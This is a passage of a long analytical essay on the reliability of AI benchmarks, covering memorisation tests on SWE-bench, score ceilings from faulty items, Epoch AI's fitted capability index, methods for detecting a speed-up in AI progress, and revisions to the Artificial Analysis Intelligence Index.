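*How good is Mythos?* gives other reasons to doubt the detector. It measured Anthropic's published chart and found a median memorisation probability of 42% for SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 35% for Verified, although OpenAI had found much less contamination in Pro than in Verified. Either Mythos Preview's training data contained more of Pro than expected, or the probabilities are unreliable. The same chart implies a score of 84.8% on Pro, but the system card's table gives 77.8%.

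Dupree's objection shows that Anthropic's test can't rule out memorisation, but not that memorisation produced the lead. Anthropic also reports similar gains on private benchmarks that are in no training data. Outsiders can't check those results, but public ones also suggest a real improvement. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model one or two months ahead of the trend in general capability. On Verified, however, it was ten months ahead, partly because the earlier plateau had flattened the trend. Most likely, Mythos Preview really was a better programmer than Opus 4.6 and its score on Verified also includes some remembered answers.

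Publishing the flagged problems would let anyone check how many are among OpenAI's 82. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticizes Anthropic for making a similar statement about Claude Opus 4.7 without saying which problems it had flagged.

A more convincing test changes the item so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, after finding most of its questions and answers in the training data. It altered the question or the image in 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two rival models scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, so memorisation had apparently done little to raise the scores.

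The same idea could separate memory from guessing on SWE-bench. A tester could change `edit_only` in the hidden tests to an equally natural name, such as `update_only`, without mentioning either name in the instructions. A model that guesses would sometimes pick the new name, while one that remembers Django's fix would keep writing the old one and fail.

### What failures mean near the ceiling

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass and a model scores 88%. For every 100 items, the model fails 12, of which ten are impossible and two are its mistakes. It passes 88 of the 90 possible items, or 98%, so someone who blames the model for all 12 failures overestimates its mistakes sixfold.

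Comparing models near the ceiling is harder, especially if some can pass a few faulty items. These four invented models took a benchmark with 90 sound items and 10 faulty ones.

| Model | Sound items solved | Faulty items passed | Score | Mistakes on sound items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 88 | 0 | 88% | 2 |
| B | 86 | 2 | 88% | 4 |
| C | 86 | 0 | 86% | 4 |
| D | 82 | 6 | 88% | 8 |

A beats C by two points, and C makes twice as many mistakes as A. B and C are also two points apart, but they do equally well on the sound items. D beats C by two points despite making twice as many mistakes. A two-point gap near the ceiling could mean that the higher-scoring model is much better, equally good, or worse. Only the results for each item can show which.

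### Whether a plateau comes from the models or the benchmark

In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. The benchmark's flaws could explain this plateau, since 80.9% is close to the simple ceiling of 83.6%, but how much they explain depends on g. If the best model passed none of the flawed problems, it had solved 97% of the sound ones, and only 13 or 14 remained. If it passed 31 flawed problems, the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it had solved 89% of the sound ones, and about 44 remained. In the first case the plateau is almost entirely due to the benchmark, while in the second better models could still score considerably higher.

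An easy first check is to run the benchmark's own reference solutions, which should all pass. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and compiled version. Anthropic ran the original programs through the hidden tests, and in 34 of the 200 tasks the original scored below 0.9. Anthropic dropped those tasks and, in the rest, ignored any test that the original failed. This check can't find tests that are too strict because they require details specific to the reference solution, since the reference solution always passes them.

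The next step is to estimate the error rate from a random sample, and the uncertainty in that estimate carries over directly to the ceiling. If 10 items in a sample of 100 are faulty, the simple ceiling could be between 83% and 94%, so a model that scores 88% may be six points below the ceiling or already above it. With 40 faulty items in a sample of 400, the range is still 87% to 93%, which includes the model's score.

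An estimated 18% to 33% of the items in Humanity's Last Exam had faults that affected scores. If models can't pass those items, the ceiling is between 67% and 82%. A model that scored 65% would then have solved between 79% and 97% of the sound questions, so it could have about a fifth of them left to solve or almost none.

Reviewing the model's own failures gives a more direct answer. A model that scores 88% on 500 items fails 60 of them, and experts can examine all 60 for less than the cost of a 400-item sample. If they find that 50 are faulty, then faulty items account for most of the gap between the model's score and 100%. The reviewers shouldn't work for the model's developer. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic says that the coding benchmark DeepSWE rejected some valid solutions because the model had been more thorough than the task required. That may be true,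 but developers have an interest in finding such cases.

The experts can't determine g from the model's failures, so they also need to review a sample of the items it passed. They can then separate its results on sound items from those on faulty ones and compare both with earlier models' results.

| Success on sound items | Success on faulty items | Likely cause of the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
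| Close to 100% | Low and steady | The benchmark has little left to measure |
| Steady, well below 100% | Steady | The models have stopped improving on these tasks |
| Steady | Rising | Models are remembering or guessing what the tests require |

Time limits and other test conditions can cause a plateau even when every item is sound. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82%. Anthropic then raised the time limit to four hours, roughly four times the original, and applied task fixes that the benchmark's maintainers had prepared for the next version. The score rose to 92.1%, which removed more than half of the failures. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3% under the same changes, which removed about a fifth of its failures. The original conditions had therefore understated the difference between the two models. Anthropic made both changes at once, so it's unclear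 how much each contributed to the gains.

One part of a combined score can also stop the total from rising. FrontierCode, for example, fails a patch that changes files outside the task's scope, even if the change is correct. Fable 5.1's overall score peaked at medium effort, while its pass rate on the criteria for correct code kept rising at higher effort. Anthropic traced the fall to small, unrequested additions, such as an extra comment in a neighbouring file. A maintainer might well reject those additions, so the rule isn't necessarily a fault, but the lower total doesn't reflect a loss of programming ability.

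## What the faults do to rankings, trends and forecasts

The effect of a benchmark's faults on a weighted average is easy to calculate. If a benchmark has 15% of the weight and a ceiling of 90%, a perfect model loses 1.5 points out of 100. On a fitted scale, the loss depends on where the model is on the curve, so the same ceiling can take one month of apparent progress from one model and eight months from another.

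### A ceiling on the fitted scale

Ho and colleagues fit each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that rises to 100%. They acknowledge in a footnote that errors could make scores level off below that, but their equation has no term for this.

Suppose a benchmark has a ceiling c because models fail all its faulty items. A model that solves a share p of the sound items then scores cp. Looking up that score on a curve that rises to 100% places the model too low by

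(1/α) · ln[(1 − cp) / (c(1 − p))]

where α is the benchmark's slope. The table gives the error for a ceiling of 90% and a slope of 5, which is close to ARC-AGI's. The last column converts it into time at 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast the leading models have improved.

| Success on sound items | Score | Units too low | Progress lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45% | 0.04 | 1 month |
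| 80% | 72% | 0.09 | 2 months |
| 90% | 81% | 0.15 | 3 months |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.23 | 5 months |
| 98% | 88.2% | 0.38 | 8 months |

The error has no upper limit because a perfect model scores 90%, which on the curve is only 0.44 units above the benchmark's difficulty. This benchmark alone can't place any model higher than that.

Distances between good models shrink as well. Models that solve 90% and 98% of the sound items are 0.34 units apart, but look only 0.11 apart when measured by their scores. This can make steady progress look like a plateau. If a developer's models start at 50% and really improve by 0.275 units every six months, they appear to gain 0.23 units in the first six months, then 0.15, 0.07 and 0.02.

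A ceiling doesn't change the order of models on a single benchmark, but it can reverse the order of two models that took different benchmarks. Suppose model A solves 95% of the sound items on the faulty benchmark, and model B scores 90% on an equally hard benchmark without faults. A is 0.15 units more capable than B, but its score of 85.5% places it 0.08 units below B.

These errors apply to a model with only one score. Scores on other benchmarks reduce them a lot, because a score near the top of the curve has little weight in the fit when the model also has one in the middle. If model A also scores 50% on a sound benchmark with the same slope, the fit places it only 0.015 units too low. But with nine benchmarks that have the same fault and only one sound benchmark, the error rises to 0.14 units, or three months. This error is therefore most likely for the leading models, since few benchmarks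 are still hard for them.

The calculations so far treat the benchmark's difficulty and slope as known. A real fit estimates both from the same scores, so the estimates absorb part of the error. For example, suppose other benchmarks have already fixed the positions of two models, which solve 20% and 95% of the sound items here and so score 18% and 85.5%. The curve through those two points has a slope of 3.8 instead of 5, and a difficulty 0.12 units too high. The fit places these two models correctly, but it places a model that solves 50% of the sound items 0.07 units too high, and one that solves 98% of them 0.13 units too low. The lower slope also reduces the benchmark's effective weight.

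Repairing a benchmark can cause the opposite error. A correction like FrontierMath's could raise a model's score from 40% to 65% without any change in the model. If the old and new scores were fitted as one benchmark with a slope of 5, the increase would look like 0.2 units of progress, or four and a half months.

The obvious remedy is to give each benchmark its own upper limit, u, making the equation score = u·σ(α(C − D)). Epoch AI already makes such an adjustment, according to Lewis's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. If so, the errors above apply to the published equation and should be smaller in the current ECI.

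But u is hard to estimate. Until several models have levelled off, the scores are consistent with either a low limit or a gentle slope. Small errors in u also have a large effect on the estimated positions of models that score near the limit. With a slope of 5, a score of 88% is 0.54 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the limit is 94%, and 0.76 units above it if the limit is 90%. That four-point difference in the limit shifts the model's position by the equivalent of almost five months of progress, and an audit of 100 items is too small to tell the two limits apart. A Bayesian fit could at least start from the audit's estimate and carry its uncertainty through to the models' positions.

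### Whether the trend depends on the benchmarks

Ho and colleagues estimate the trend at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To see how much this depended on their choice of benchmarks, they repeated the estimate 100 times, each time dropping a random fraction of the benchmarks and refitting the scale. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.64, so no small group of benchmarks is responsible for the result.

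Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. For example, a pool might contain 36 benchmarks for mathematics and coding, where models improve by 0.6 units a year, and four for office work, where they improve by 0.2. If we simplify by treating the overall trend as the average over benchmarks, it is 0.56. A random draw of 30 benchmarks includes between zero and four of the office benchmarks, so its trend is always between 0.55 and 0.60. If office work had half the weight, the trend would be 0.40, far below the result of any draw, because every draw consists mostly of mathematics and coding benchmarks.

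The same goes for errors. If a fifth of the items in most benchmarks are faulty, roughly a fifth will be faulty in most random subsets too. A more informative test would drop a whole group of benchmarks at once, such as all those on mathematics or all those with many known errors.

Ho and colleagues tested whether developers train their models for the benchmarks they publicise. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with ten on which none had, all from 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised benchmarks, which is between two and three months of progress. (Ho and colleagues call it a sixth of a year, but at 0.55 units a year it is 0.22 of a year.) Random divisions of the same benchmarks produced a difference at least that large 22% of the time on average, so the result is not statistically significant.

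With only 19 benchmarks, a test like this could easily miss a real effect of a few months. It also can't detect training that raises scores equally in both groups, as could happen if developers train models on competition mathematics and the unpublicised benchmarks require the same skills.

The choice of starting date changed the trend more than most of the random draws did. Ho and colleagues' main analysis uses only data from 2023 onwards because earlier scores are scarce. Including the earlier scores lowered the trend to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46.

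### Forecasts and time horizons

Ho and colleagues extend the trend line from late 2025 and forecast that the best model in October 2028 will have a capability of about 4.4 units. They compare this gain to repeating the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 three times.

So far, the line has been too low. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5, and its ECI of 174 is 24 points higher, or about one unit. At 0.55 units a year, the gain would have been about 16 points. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and changed its fitting method. But when Ho and colleagues tested the method on past data, a line fitted to the data up to September 2024 also slightly underestimated the following year. This was probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

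A capability of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues convert it into a METR time horizon. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula magnifies errors in C. If a ceiling places a model 0.23 units too low, its predicted time horizon is less than half the correct value. The forecast time horizon for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, since the formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, and 17 40-hour weeks would be only 680 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need most of a year to finish a 1,900-hour task.

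The link to METR's mostly software-based tasks has an R² of 0.85, but it can't show that a model could do 17 weeks of legal or managerial work. Lewis adds that a time horizon is itself close to a benchmark score. It roughly doubles for every six percentage points a model gains on METR's tasks. The correlation therefore mostly shows that models which do well on METR's software tasks also do well on other benchmarks. It still helps predict one score from the other, but both could share the same faults.

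### Detecting a speed-up

A speed-up in AI progress could be an early sign that AI is helping to build better AI. Ho and colleagues look for one by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time of models that were the most capable when released. A computer chooses the date where the lines meet. If the second line is at least twice as steep as the first, they count it as a speed-up.

They tested the method on synthetic data, where they knew whether a speed-up had happened. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if the speed-up affected all models. Increasing the noise from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

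The method's main weakness is false alarms. In synthetic data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, an alarm would therefore raise a 20% estimate of the chance of one to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

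On real data, the method puts the break in April 2024. Progress was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times as fast. That is just short of the method's threshold, so it didn't detect a speed-up. Including data from before 2023 gives a ratio of about 1.7. METR's time horizons seem to support a speed-up, because their doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024, a ratio of 1.75.

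Lewis doubts that this agreement counts as independent support. Developers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as reasoning models appeared. When he ran Ho and colleagues' code, the newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones on average. If the mix of subjects shifted towards what the new models were best at, the scale would show faster progress even without a faster rate of progress across all subjects.

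Lewis finds a similar join in METR's tasks. About a quarter of them are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. A longer task requires getting many short steps right, so a small improvement on each step can greatly improve success on the whole task. METR's trend bends upwards at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its estimated time horizon fell by about 25%. This strange result suggests that the two kinds of task don't fit well on one curve.

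WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, shows no speed-up in 2024, which fits Lewis's explanation. But he calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be steeper, which the fit can account for, and reasoning models may really have sped up progress. A better test would place each model using only benchmarks that existed before it, so that nobody could have designed them around its strengths.

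The false-alarm rate doesn't cover this problem, because the benchmarks in the synthetic data became harder at a steady rate and nobody adapted them to the latest models. They also had no score ceilings. A ceiling could hide a real speed-up by pushing the best models' scores closer together.

### Anthropic's use of the index

Anthropic has used a version of the ECI to help assess whether its models meet a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold concerns models that could dramatically speed up AI research, roughly by doubling the pace of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the index as a way to rule this out. If capability isn't rising faster than before, AI is probably not speeding up progress, but a faster rise would have to be investigated to find its cause.

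Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fitted two lines, but it used its own leading models and chose the breakpoints itself, trying each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slopes come from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, unofficial notes on the card.

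| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Capability rose faster than before whichever breakpoint one uses, but the size of the change is very uncertain. The ratio of 4.28 depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6. Over such a short period, a three-point error in its score would change the slope by 18 points a year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the result, describes the jump as about half a year's normal progress in two months and asks whether it marks the start of a faster trend.

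Most of the benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic computed the error bars by refitting the scale on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks, so they can't reflect a bias that all the benchmarks share.

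Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress, for four reasons.

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the gains to human research, done without much help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic published few details because the research is confidential. It gave more to outside reviewers.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that produced it, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.
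- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Research also depends on computing power, and Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

Anthropic relied mainly on its daily use of the model, so the index was not decisive. The model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, but the company held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

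Using the index to rule out a speed-up is riskier than using it to look for one. Score ceilings and a shortage of hard benchmarks both tend to make the best models look closer together than they are, so a real speed-up could look like steady progress. The line did bend upwards with Mythos Preview, but the true speed-up could be larger than the measured one.

Later results suggest a single jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9. That is a gain of 2.4 points in two months, or about 14 a year, close to the rate before Mythos Preview. If AI had been speeding up its own development, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was, but both were above it by similar amounts. (The 95% intervals are 157.3 to 165.4 and 156.2 to 162.8, so the data are also consistent with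 a much larger gain or none.) Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, released between the two, were on the old trend line, but they didn't affect the slope calculation because both were less capable than Mythos Preview.

METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and found results consistent with roughly normal progress, although METR's tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again describes the model's contribution to AI research as in line with current trends.

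### Order, distance and real-world effect

These slopes and ratios treat equal distances on the scale as equal amounts of progress. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI capability justifies this. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A ranking needs only a rough link between scores and ability, but a claim about distance needs two almost exact links, one between the score and what the test measures, and one between what the test measures and the ability people care about.

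The distances between models on a fitted scale depend on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). The data therefore can't show which curve is right, and the two imply different distances near the top and bottom. Lewis thinks this choice has little effect on the overall trend. He is more concerned that the fit gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, stretched or shifted. If chess puzzles and coding tasks could each have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

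How large an advance appears depends on the unit used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, that one update added more capability than all the AI research before it. On the ECI, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, the update was an ordinary step. Lewis regards the two charts as the same trend plotted on different scales, and sees nothing in the data that makes either scale the true one.

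People's impressions of progress don't always match the distances on a combined scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is about 1.0 unit above GPT-4, and GPT-4 is only 0.6 above GPT-3, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that GPT-3 is misplaced because early data are scarce. Lewis thinks the distances simply follow from the assumptions used to fit the scale.

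One reader replied that almost everyone who works on these measures already agrees with him. Another pointed out that even temperature scales were hard to establish. Engineers deal with such problems by choosing a concrete outcome and checking whether the available measurements predict it.

That reply suggests that the ECI is useful for predicting benchmark scores. A distance on its scale corresponds to a definite change in the odds of passing items on a particular benchmark. That is all a forecaster needs to predict next year's scores, and the forecaster can check the prediction when the scores come out. The claim that AI capability is growing twice as fast as before needs much more support, because a different curve or set of benchmarks could change the ratio.

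Lewis also accepts that people can tell a very large gap from a small one without exact units. The 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 surely represent a bigger change than the five between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but calling it almost five times as big would take the scale too literally. The safest claim is that one model ranks above another when the gap is large. When models are close, even their order can depend on the domain mix.

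Claims about real-world effects need evidence from outside the benchmarks. According to Lewis, the best time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup. He considers economic measures such as employment and revenue the least bad summary of AI's importance, because people already know why those measures matter. But their trends aren't necessarily safe to extrapolate. One reader noted that Anthropic's revenue, if its trend continued, would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years.

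## Repairing a composite score and reporting it fairly

A developer can reduce most of these problems by correcting faulty items, retiring saturated benchmarks, changing the weights, adding private and work-based tests, estimating each benchmark's ceiling, and publishing results by domain. Artificial Analysis tried most of these repairs on its Intelligence Index in 2026. It released at least nine versions between January and November, five of which changed which benchmarks the index included.

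| Version | Month | Main changes | Stated reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | January | Dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench; added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt | Leading models had nearly mastered the old tests |
| 4.1 | June | Raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%; dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions | More realistic tasks; IFBench was saturated |
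| 4.2 | September | Dropped GPQA Diamond; added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond was saturated; private tests are harder to game |
| 4.3 | September | Moved to a harder Terminal-Bench; replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA | Harder and broader tasks, more of them private |
| 5.0 | October | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; upgraded three benchmarks and dropped three | Most of the weight on private tests for the first time |

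By version 5.0, none of the ten benchmarks in version 4.0 was still in its original form. Four remained as newer editions: AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench.

### Correcting items and graders

Corrections are easiest when the developer can regrade saved answers. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) corrected answer keys in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. It also raised the time limit for programs in SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, from 60 to 300 seconds, because correct but slow programs had failed under the old limit.

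Such corrections usually change the total only slightly. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI graders of three benchmarks with a newer model and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the one-point gap between the two leading models that summer. A grading error too small to matter for most purposes could therefore determine which model ranks first.

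Correcting one benchmark has a small effect on a composite score, partly because each benchmark has a limited weight. A correction as large as FrontierMath's, which may have added 25 points to one model's score, would add only 2.5 points to an index that gave the benchmark a tenth of the total weight.

Deleting a faulty item is quicker than correcting it, but the items hardest to correct are often the most difficult to solve, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath. Cleaning a benchmark mainly by deletion can therefore make it easier as well as more accurate.

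### Retiring saturated benchmarks

Models had little room left to improve on the three benchmarks that Artificial Analysis dropped in January. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 96.9% on AIME 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. It names contamination as one possible reason for the high scores.

When a benchmark is retired, its replacement may be too hard to distinguish between weaker models. On CritPt, GPT-5.2 did best with 11.6%, and several models solved no problems. The new benchmark could separate the leaders but not the models at the bottom, which MMLU-Pro could still have ranked. The older tests may therefore be more useful to a company choosing between small, cheap models.

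Retiring a benchmark also changes the index's mix of domains. AIME 2025 was the only purely mathematical benchmark in version 3.0, and Artificial Analysis has not added another since. Retiring it because models had saturated competition mathematics therefore reduced the index's tilt towards mathematics.

### Reweighting towards the use in question

Changing the weights in a composite score requires no new tests if the developer has published scores by category. For example, Mistral Large 4 has a total score of 26 when its four categories are weighted equally. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories for a sixth each, its total would be about 31.

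Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for six fields, including law, medicine and finance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, it derives the skills for each field from O\*NET's job tasks and weights them by how often they occur there. Claude Fable 5 led all six indices when they came out, but the order of the models below the top few changed considerably from field to field. Changing the weights can't make up for missing tasks, though, and the legal index draws partly on HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA, none of which specifically tests legal work.

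Data alone cannot determine the weights in a composite score. Vyas's *LLM Benchmarks* describes an index from Vals AI that weights sectors by their contribution to US output, about $2 trillion for finance and $360 billion for law. Finance therefore counts more than five times as much as law. That weighting suits a question about economic output, but not a law firm's choice of model.

Different choices can also produce different winners. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a score of 61 for Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Fable 5. On the ECI, Opus 5 scored 159 and Fable 5 scored 161. When gaps are this small, anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can often choose which model ranks first. Publishing the weights before testing the models would prevent this.

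### Private tests

The main argument for private tests is that developers can't train a model on items they have never seen. The weight of private tests in the Artificial Analysis index rose from 18% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2, 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5.0. These figures include benchmarks with public questions but secret answers.

*How far behind are open models?* offers some evidence that the problem is real. It compares closed models with open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On private benchmarks, the best open models performed about as well as the best closed models from eight to ten months earlier. The gap was much smaller on public benchmarks, which the post suggests is because developers of open models trained towards the tests or failed to filter them out of the training data. It also warns that several of the "private" benchmarks weren't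 fully private, and that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which would widen the gap.

Version 5.0 seemed to confirm this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best open model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. (That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download.) *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributes the wider gap to private questions and the greater weight of agent tasks.

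Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the two gaps IT之家 picks out as the most striking are on public benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. That benchmark has a 10% weight, so it alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. That benchmark was new, and a new public test can, for a while, offer much the same protection as a private one because developers have had little time to train on it. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another public benchmark, with 67%.

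Because Artificial Analysis changed so much at once, the totals can't show how much of the gap came from private tests. A better experiment would compare models on public and private items from the same source. AutomationBench would suit this, since the index uses only a private part of it.

The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't audit them. People found the broken tests in SWE-Bench Pro because anyone could read its public tasks. A similar fault in AA-Briefcase could go unnoticed for much longer, since Artificial Analysis wrote the benchmark, runs it and oversees the grading. The company publishes a smaller set of tasks, which shows what the private tasks are like but not how many of them are faulty. It could let an outside reviewer examine a random sample of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rate.

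Using private items also weakens their protection. Testing a commercial model usually means sending every question to servers its developer controls, so the test stays private only if the developer doesn't keep the questions and train on them.

### Work-based tests and their graders

Work-based tests fix the problem of unrealistic tasks, but experts have to judge the results, which is slow and expensive. Experts are also inconsistent. For example, maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already accepted.

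Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to test hundreds of models. In AA-Briefcase, it uses panels of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assigns each verdict to one of them. This reduces the risk that a judge favours its own developer's models. FrontierCode 2.0 is supposed to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch, but Artificial Analysis says that automatic tests and an AI judge with a marking guide grade the patches.

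A panel doesn't help if all three judges make the same mistake. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human graders' pass rate for older models but was far too lenient with newer ones. An index that uses AI judges therefore needs to check them against human graders again whenever much stronger models appear, even if only on a few dozen results.

The most realistic tests may not fit into a composite score. Epoch AI describes Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs, and expects more evaluations like it, run as repeated case studies. Such a case study can reveal problems that no benchmark includes, but it doesn't produce a percentage to average with benchmark scores.

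### Ceilings and domain scores

Estimating a ceiling requires an expert audit of each benchmark. Reviewing 100 items from each of the nine benchmarks in the current index, or every item in the smaller ones, would mean 767 items. If two experts each spent two hours on every item, the audit would take about 3,070 hours, or nearly two working years. Artificial Analysis changed its suite five times in 2026, so the audit could easily be out of date before it was finished.

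It would be more practical to require each benchmark's developer to pay for an audit before the benchmark enters the index. The index's developer could then combine the audit results. If between 5% and 10% of the items in every benchmark were faulty, and a perfect model passed between none and half of them, the ceiling for the total would be between 90 and 97.5. This range matters little for a model with a total of 58, but it can matter a great deal on an individual benchmark where the same model scores 85%.

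Publishing domain scores is the easiest repair, since the developer already has them. When version 5.0 came out, Opus 5.5 led Astra by one point overall. IT之家 reports that Opus 5.5 was first on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, while Astra was first on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt. Given these results, a physicist and a programmer might reasonably choose different models.

Domain scores are less precise than the total because they rely on fewer items. If the 40 CritPt problems are treated as a sample of similar ones, the score of a model that solves half of them has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points. A small difference between models on one benchmark is therefore even weaker evidence of a real difference in ability than a small difference in the total.

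### The cost to comparisons over time

Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on version 4.0 of the index in June 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, which is much harder. Putting both scores on one chart would make it look as if Anthropic's best public model hadn't improved in five months. On the ECI, the same two models scored 161 and 174.

The scores of unchanged models show how large the breaks are. The figures for version 3.0 are from Aigazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*.

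| Change of version | Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 51 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 |
| 4.1 to 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 |
| 4.1.1 to 4.3 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| 4.3 to 5.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |

Most of the fall in scores in January came from changing which benchmarks were in the index. In an index of ten equally weighted benchmarks, replacing AIME 2025 with CritPt would by itself lower GPT-5.2's total by 8.5 points, because the model scored 96.9% on AIME 2025 and 11.6% on CritPt.

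Subtracting a fixed number of points can't repair the break, because the models' scores don't all change by the same amount. In January, the three scores fell by 22, 25 and 21 points, which moved Gemini 3 Pro from a tie for first place to third. Later breaks moved scores in both directions.

Artificial Analysis knew about this drawback. It says it held back changes to keep the index stable while companies launched major models, then released version 4.2 early because the leading models were improving so quickly. Keeping the index stable would have made new scores easier to compare with old ones, but the index would have become less and less informative about the newest models.

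Testing old models again on each new version would preserve the comparison. A full run of version 4.0 cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Fable 5, so rerunning ten such models would cost between $50,000 and $100,000. Developers also withdraw models, which can prevent retesting. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public when version 4.1 came out.

A fitted scale avoids much of this expense. It keeps the old benchmarks, adds the new ones and refits everything, so a model from 2023 can stay on the scale without being retested. Globaia, which runs a public dashboard on AI progress, switched to the ECI from the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 because version 5 of that index included only the newest models.

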